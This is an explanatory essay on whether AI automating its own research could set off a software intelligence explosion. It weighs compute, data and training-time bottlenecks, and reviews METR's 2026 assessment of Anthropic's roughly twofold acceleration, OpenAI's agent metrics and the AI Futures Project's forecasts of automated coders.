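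Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then grows without limit while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double. If σ is about 0.83, software progress can reach roughly 30 times today's pace, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. If σ is 1 or more, there is no upper limit.

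Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case:

| Value of σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share of research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | New ideas get easier to find as software improves (β is below 0) |

The condition in the last row is implausible, because if it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. The condition in the middle row is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing power and a third to labour. An explosion would then require r to exceed 3, and all of their central estimates are well below that.

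Whitfill and Wu define an explosion as growth that speeds up without bound. A σ slightly below 1 rules that out but may allow years of progress within months. At 30 times today's pace, a year's progress would take 12 days. If β is close to 1, each doubling of software efficiency roughly halves the growth rate once research effort hits its limit, so the burst could not last.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and labor are substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

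Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models rather than a given amount of raw computing power. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the same observations give a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without more frontier-sized experiments.

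Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing power in a different way.

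The disagreement is over how much small experiments reveal about large models. Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small training runs. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from small runs can prevent the bottleneck only if AI researchers keep getting better at it.

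Better software could also relieve the shortage directly by letting each experiment run on fewer chips. Suppose doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. The two inputs then grow together, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion whatever the value of σ. But companies would use the same gains to build more advanced frontier models. If useful experiments have to grow in scale with those models, each will need as many chips as before.

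### Data

Models also need training data, and human-written data may run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies pay human experts to demonstrate tasks for AI to copy, but people may struggle to demonstrate what a superhuman AI should do.

AI can produce its own training data when there is a reliable way to check the answers. For example, a model can attempt many mathematics or coding problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research suits this approach well because an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure whether the new model is better. In biology, by contrast, checking an idea may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

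A shortage of data might therefore limit what an explosion produces more than it affects whether one happens. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which AI improves rapidly at the tasks that AI companies measure in their own research, but not at most other valuable work.

Better data may already be the main source of software progress. As evidence, Epoch AI's essay cites the billions of dollars companies spend on data, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power used to train the original. Distillation can't drive an explosion alone, because it requires an existing, more capable model. But automated researchers could also filter data, write new problems and build better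 practice environments, which might be enough to keep the loop going.

### Tasks that resist automation

AI might become excellent at most of the research process but stay poor at the rest, and even a few remaining tasks could limit the overall speedup. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as ever to do the other 10%, research would be ten times faster. If AI did 99% of the work instantly, research would be a hundred times faster.

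Research taste may be one gap in AI's abilities, and there are also more ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. AI can also score well on a benchmark without speeding up real projects much.

An explosion might begin before AI can do every research task. In a theoretical model by Davidson and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI can set off an explosion despite bottlenecks from tasks that are hard to automate, if it automates both software and hardware research quickly enough. This result depends on faster hardware progress as well as faster software progress. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

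### Long training runs

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding more AI researchers does not make a run already under way finish sooner. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of the loop the "generation time". The growth law effectively sets it to zero, as if each improvement immediately helped to find the next.

Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every doubling took at least three months, only a finite number could fit into any finite period, so the speed would always stay finite.

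Li and colleagues likewise prove that any fixed delay before new software joins the research prevents an explosion in their model. By "explosion" they mean reaching infinity in a finite time, so their result still allows growth easily fast enough to compress years of progress into months. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of factors of ten by which software has improved would eventually multiply by about 3.7 every year. At that rate, software 100 times better than at the start would be more than 10 million times better than at the start a year later.

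Companies may also be able to avoid some of the wait for training to finish. They can train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch, and more efficient methods can shorten a full run. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes a version of its model in which new systems train from scratch and some of the software progress goes into shortening those runs, and its broad conclusions stay the same.

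Ord is more sceptical of shortcuts. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model within seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes a good researcher, so the gains would soon run out. He thinks each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time. If so, progress would speed up as AI replaces human researchers, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off as it approaches the limits of the hardware, algorithms or data.

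### Whether the loop is strong enough

Chan and colleagues conclude only that there is a coherent path to a software-driven intelligence explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. They consider the evidence on diminishing returns favourable but limited, and the evidence on computing power mixed. They acknowledge that there is little or no direct evidence on stubborn tasks and long training runs.

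Others weigh the same material differently. Epoch AI's essay leans towards the view that limited computing power will prevent an extreme acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a single year. In a note from METR (2026), two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* write that they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

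The condition that r exceeds 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues extend it to the present, when people and AI share the work. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds software improvements faster. The strength of this feedback loop is the product of these two effects, and progress accelerates by itself if that product exceeds β.

They roughly calculate that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the feedback loop was still too weak, though it was getting stronger.

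The 9% figure comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it may change as companies publish better measurements. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to reveal how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

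## What has been measured inside AI companies

In the second half of 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look at how much AI speeds up the companies that build it. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how their researchers use AI, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years, and its staff felt about 12 times faster at their work, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Much of the gap exists because the figures measure different things: how much work AI produces, how productive people feel, and how quickly models improve.

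### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure what AI can do on its own. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI attempt the same tasks. The AI succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and the AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. An AI with a five-hour horizon at 50% should complete about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, though it may finish them in a few minutes.

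For years METR estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. METR revised the test in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of the computing budget.

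Cotra, an experienced forecaster, underestimated the faster trend (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In January 2026, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

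But the 95% confidence interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model could have been anywhere from hardly better than the old one to 13 times better. Cotra gives two reasons for the uncertainty. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. The best models were also solving nearly everything in the test, which made it hard to tell them apart.

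The original test had especially few long tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counted 170 tasks, of which 66 took people no more than 30 seconds. Only seven came from a set of AI research problems that all take at least eight hours. Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time, and the models have kept improving in the meantime. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

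A more basic limitation is that the test tasks have a clear goal and a way to score the result. In a real research project, someone has to decide on the goal, and the code may depend on years of other people's undocumented choices. An AI with a very long time horizon could still be of limited help with such a project.

### How much work people hand to AI

In mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

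More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic itself, in *When AI builds itself*, called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in the wider software industry in 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Much of the extra code therefore never reached users or went into products they did not want.

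Another of Anthropic's figures shows that a gain on a benchmark can differ greatly from a company's overall speedup. Anthropic runs an internal test of how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic's real training runs did not become 52 times cheaper, presumably because its engineers had already removed most of the obvious waste from the code they use daily.

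A stricter measure is the share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision, which excludes work where a person guides every step. Anthropic put this share at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. On its own, a 26% share would speed up research only modestly, by about 35% if AI did that work instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest. For forecasters, the rapid rise is more striking than the level.

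In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

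These are hours spent, which may or may not produce anything useful. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly, so AI cannot account for the whole increase. Some of the more convincing evidence comes from the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

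People still made most of the important choices. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents working unaided completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

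The Rundown AI's headline, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), omits the word "delegated". Researchers choose which tasks to delegate and have little reason to include those they expect an agent to fail, so the 46% does not measure the share of all two-to-four-hour research tasks that AI can do. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement.

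OpenAI's figure is still a useful check on the time horizons. A success rate near 50% on tasks of two to four hours means a horizon of roughly that length on real research work. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released many months earlier, was about 12 hours. The comparison is crude, because the models differ and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, but it suggests that AI does considerably better on tidy test problems than on real work inside a research organisation.

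### How much faster people think they work

A company could also ask its staff how much AI helps them. Forecasters want to know the labour uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of research or engineering staff, but this question is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one precise version, in which a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would be equally happy with its present situation or with one where nobody had AI but every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. That speed-up would have to apply to everything they do, including meetings and thinking.

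Anthropic had suggested a figure of about four for its Mythos model. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post, thought that was very unlikely on this definition, and would have radically shortened his timelines if he had believed it. Someone who finishes coding tasks four times as fast might sincerely answer "four" to a survey question, but their uplift would be fourfold only if AI helped equally with the rest of their job.

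Anthropic had already been criticized over a staff survey in February 2026, which it cited in a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In its review, METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, that its answer options were too coarse and that its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It added that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

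A randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 gave it particular reason to distrust surveys. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but people may still be poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

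METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that the results were too unreliable to show AI's current effect on productivity. The main reason was that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful. Those who refuse are probably the ones who benefit most, so a trial of the remaining developers would tend to underestimate the benefit.

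Anthropic's figure of 12 came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. In October, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR gave these polls little weight.

Even careful respondents would struggle with the question, because AI changes what people choose to do. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip certain experiments when an idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The extra experiments are ones people previously decided were not worth a day's work, so a researcher who runs 12 times as many experiments may be learning much less than 12 times as much.

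### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

Suppose a team needs two days to prepare an experiment and three days to run it. If AI doubles the staff's productivity, preparation takes one day and each experiment takes four days instead of five, so the team gets results only 25% faster. Even if preparation took no time, results would come only 67% faster.

A sensible team would prepare the next experiment while one runs and run several at once, but then it would run short of chips. If it has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, staff who could prepare 200 can still run only 100. Picking the best 100 helps, but less than running all 200 would.

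In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses Greenblatt's simple formula for this trade-off, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research chips^0.45. If the number of chips stays the same, doubling labour raises the pace by a factor of about 1.46, and doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

The exponents are a judgement, and the answer depends on them. If the exponent for labour were a third, which is roughly labour's share of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, the same uplift would do less:

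| Labour uplift | Pace of software progress (exponent 0.55) | Pace of software progress (exponent ⅓) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |

The last row shows that a twelvefold uplift might be compatible with progress only about twice as fast, but this requires the lower exponent. A simpler explanation is that the true uplift was well below 12.

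Overall AI progress speeds up even less than software progress, because part of it comes from training models on more chips. If the additional chips provided half of the normal improvement, a 46% rise in the pace of software progress would raise the overall pace by 23%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These complications are a reason to measure the models' progress directly. METR tried to do this between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

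The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Single benchmarks are poor for tracking progress over years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones get almost everything right. The index is built by jointly estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. The pace of progress is the slope of the scores over time. If scores rose by 10 points a year in one period and by 19 in the next, progress would be 1.9 times as fast in the second period.

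METR compared the period after October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists its estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
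| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in about one year as it previously had in nearly two. Even the lower end of the 95% interval is a substantial acceleration. However, Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale.

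The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the index's scale. An index has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and therefore how much better a model must be to go from 90% to 95% on a test. Different assumptions stretch or compress the top of the scale, where the newest models are. By varying them, METR got estimates as low as 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, and as high as 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks were also increasingly saturated, so they had few difficult questions left to separate the newest models.

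METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so including those developers could make the comparison less accurate. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, and the published data are not enough to tell which is right.

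It was also unclear whether progress had sped up or had jumped only once. Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models, but *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the Mythos*, a forum post written before METR's assessment, pointed out that the model seemed to belong to a new and larger tier. If the jump came only from Anthropic using an unusual amount of computing power, later models would return to a slower trend. The post also suggested that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

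METR could test whether Mythos was a single jump because it had scores for unreleased models. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, not from its public release. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a one-time step and the underlying pace staying the same. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation because they continue the steeper trend. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

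The choice of starting period remains a weakness. If Anthropic was unusually slow between March 2024 and October 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high. It also notes that the estimate could be too low, because fuller automation of research may be closer than METR thinks.

METR's conclusion is limited to "well-specified" tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. News coverage tended to omit this condition. For example, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. Nobody has an equally good index for vaguer abilities, such as research taste, so these may be improving faster or slower than benchmark scores.

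### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

An acceleration is a sign of a feedback loop only if AI is causing it. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, AI would have added about 0.7, and without AI the pace would have reached about 1.2 times its old level.

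The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it, and that one person METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli argues that AI's direct share of the gain is below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to test ideas before they train a full model. If AI lets researchers prepare more experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research computing power doubles the pace, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. By that accounting, AI would be directly responsible for a little less than half of the gain.

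AI might still be the underlying cause, since it gave Anthropic more reason to buy the extra chips. The distinction matters more for what happens next, because a company can give all its researchers a better model within a day but has to buy or reassign chips to meet their demand for computing power. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends on research computing power, which cannot keep doubling as easily as the software improves.

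Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no clear obstacle to progress speeding up even more in the coming year. This finding bears directly on the theoretical arguments about chips and diminishing returns, but it is hard to assess. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see which ones METR considered or how close any of them might be.

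The acceleration so far comes mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR reported that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers go faster.

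The public can therefore check the benchmark index, the least decisive part of the case, but not the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on a figure near two. Mowshowitz infers from this that the full case is stronger than the published one. That is plausible, since METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and so had no obvious wish to find one. But the team was not unanimous, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

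METR's independence had limits. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Its staff did not ask to test the unreleased models themselves and relied on Anthropic's records. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticised a company's redactions.

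In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

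The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, nearly four months before METR's findings became public.

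## How the measurements are turned into dates

To turn a measured pace of progress into a date, a forecaster has to choose what to extrapolate, decide what level of it counts as the milestone, and guess whether the trend will change before then. Five days after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace, the AI Futures Project published a forecast, based largely on that estimate, that SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

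Forecasters have extrapolated several quantities. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes the oldest method, which estimates when computers will match the computing power of the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 version estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-like system, allowed for better algorithms, and gave a median of 2050. Revenue can also be extrapolated. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and that figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The update calls this extrapolation somewhat silly, since every fast-growing technology sector so far has eventually levelled off.

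The AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate AI capabilities. Its forecasts are the easiest to examine in detail because it has published its model, settings and revisions.

### A model in three stages

The model simulates software research at a leading AI company. Its inputs include projections of the company's computing power and human workforce, and its main output is how much AI speeds up the research over time. Nobody knows the right settings, so the program runs the simulation many times, drawing each setting from a range every time. Data support some of these ranges, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The median date for a milestone is the date by which half of the runs have reached it.

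The first stage ends with AC. The original version of the model started from METR's time horizons and a guess about how long a horizon an AC would need. It then adjusted the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's own contribution to research, and for possible superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the last. The argument for superexponential growth is that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

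This choice alone can move the forecast by years. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the model's median for AC was 2029. Switching to an ordinary exponential, with everything else unchanged, moved the median to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030.

The required horizon was just as uncertain. Kokotajlo did not know whether AC would need a horizon of one month at 80% reliability or one of 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years takes a little over ten doublings. At four months per doubling, this uncertainty alone changes the date by more than three years.

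The second stage runs from AC to SAR. Coding is now automatic, but the company still has a limited number of chips for experiments, so progress depends heavily on choosing good experiments. The stage is short if AI already has good research taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly as the company trains more capable models.

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the model calculates whether progress speeds up or fades. The project focuses particularly on a case in which only research taste improves. In this case, *b* is the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. This ratio depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how fast new ideas become harder to find. If *b* is below 1, better taste alone keeps research accelerating.

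*AI 2027* assumed a comparable figure of about 0.7. In the December model, the median was 1.2 on Lifland's settings, though 38% of the simulations had a value below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, six doublings (a 64-fold increase) take about 18 months when *b* is 0.7 and about five years when it is 1.2. Doublings come sooner in the full model because the company also keeps adding chips. There was no long series of measurements of research taste, so the project estimated its growth from how quickly AI had passed through the human range at other skills.

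### Later dates, then earlier ones

The project has revised its forecasts repeatedly, and the causes were quite different each time:

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | |
| December 2025 | 2030 (AC) | Mid-2032 (AC) | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (AC) | Mid-2030 (AC) | Faster growth in time horizons |
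| August 2026 | November 2027 (AC) | January 2030 (AC) | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes faster AI progress than most of its authors expected at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". One of the forecasting models behind it, run with median settings, put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. Lifland didn't fully trust the modelling and gave a later personal median of 2030.

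The rebuilt model of December 2025 moved the January 2027 date to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* breaks down the five years:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
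| Including the chips needed for experiments | 1 year |

Most of this change came from correcting mistakes and omissions rather than from new evidence about AI. The old model left out diminishing returns before full automation, so if AI doubled the research effort and then stopped improving, software in the model would grow twice as fast forever. A bug also made it overstate how much AI would help on the way to the superhuman coder.

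Kokotajlo then added a year to the model's output, mainly out of caution, despite an intuition that AC could not be more than five years away.

By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) measured the change from late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland, both slightly earlier than the dates in the December post. METR had improved its test, and new models were continuing the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5.

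Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for AC from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, this removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months, from the forecast. A strong new model therefore shortened the forecast in two ways, by steepening the trend and by leading him to require a shorter horizon.

### Extrapolating the speed-up itself

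In August 2026 the project added two methods that don't use time horizons. Its favourite starts from coding uplift, which is labour uplift for software engineers alone. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Lifland and colleagues give the result as May 2028. Changing one number at a time in the same formula shows which of them matter:

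| Setting changed | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift at AC is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift in August 2026 was already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift in August 2026 was only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The method's great advantage over time horizons is that the required level hardly matters. The current level does matter a lot, though, and the evidence for it was poor. The figure of 4 came from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the figure of 1.04 was the bottom of the range in a METR trial that probably underestimated the benefit. The 3.5-month doubling time also came from staff surveys, after an adjustment for Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's usual trend. The AI Futures Project thought employees probably overestimate their uplift, but pointed out that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth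 rate much.

One reader objected in a comment that a growing speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. If AI produces nothing on its own, a company with no humans produces nothing, however many AI coders it has. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI eventually masters every coding task. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the project sets the curve's ceiling above 100%. A ceiling of exactly 100% would leave some important tasks to people forever, which the project considers unrealistic.

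The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecast of the index gives a forecast of revenue. The forecasters still had to guess how much a company with an AC would earn. They also assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident. The three methods used different data, but the same few people chose the settings for all of them. They acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing some of the settings.

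The forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and thought the model's forecast was overconfident. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030. Halstead lowered this to 60%, partly because AI's poor judgement and unreliable behaviour might hold it back even after its technical skills were good enough.

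All three also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate delay by governments or companies wouldn't refute those forecasts.

### Checking *AI 2027* against events

The project also uses the scenario as a forecasting method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. More data raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures to include and how to average them.

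The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AC arriving 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, the same progress takes 2.33 years, so AC arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028.

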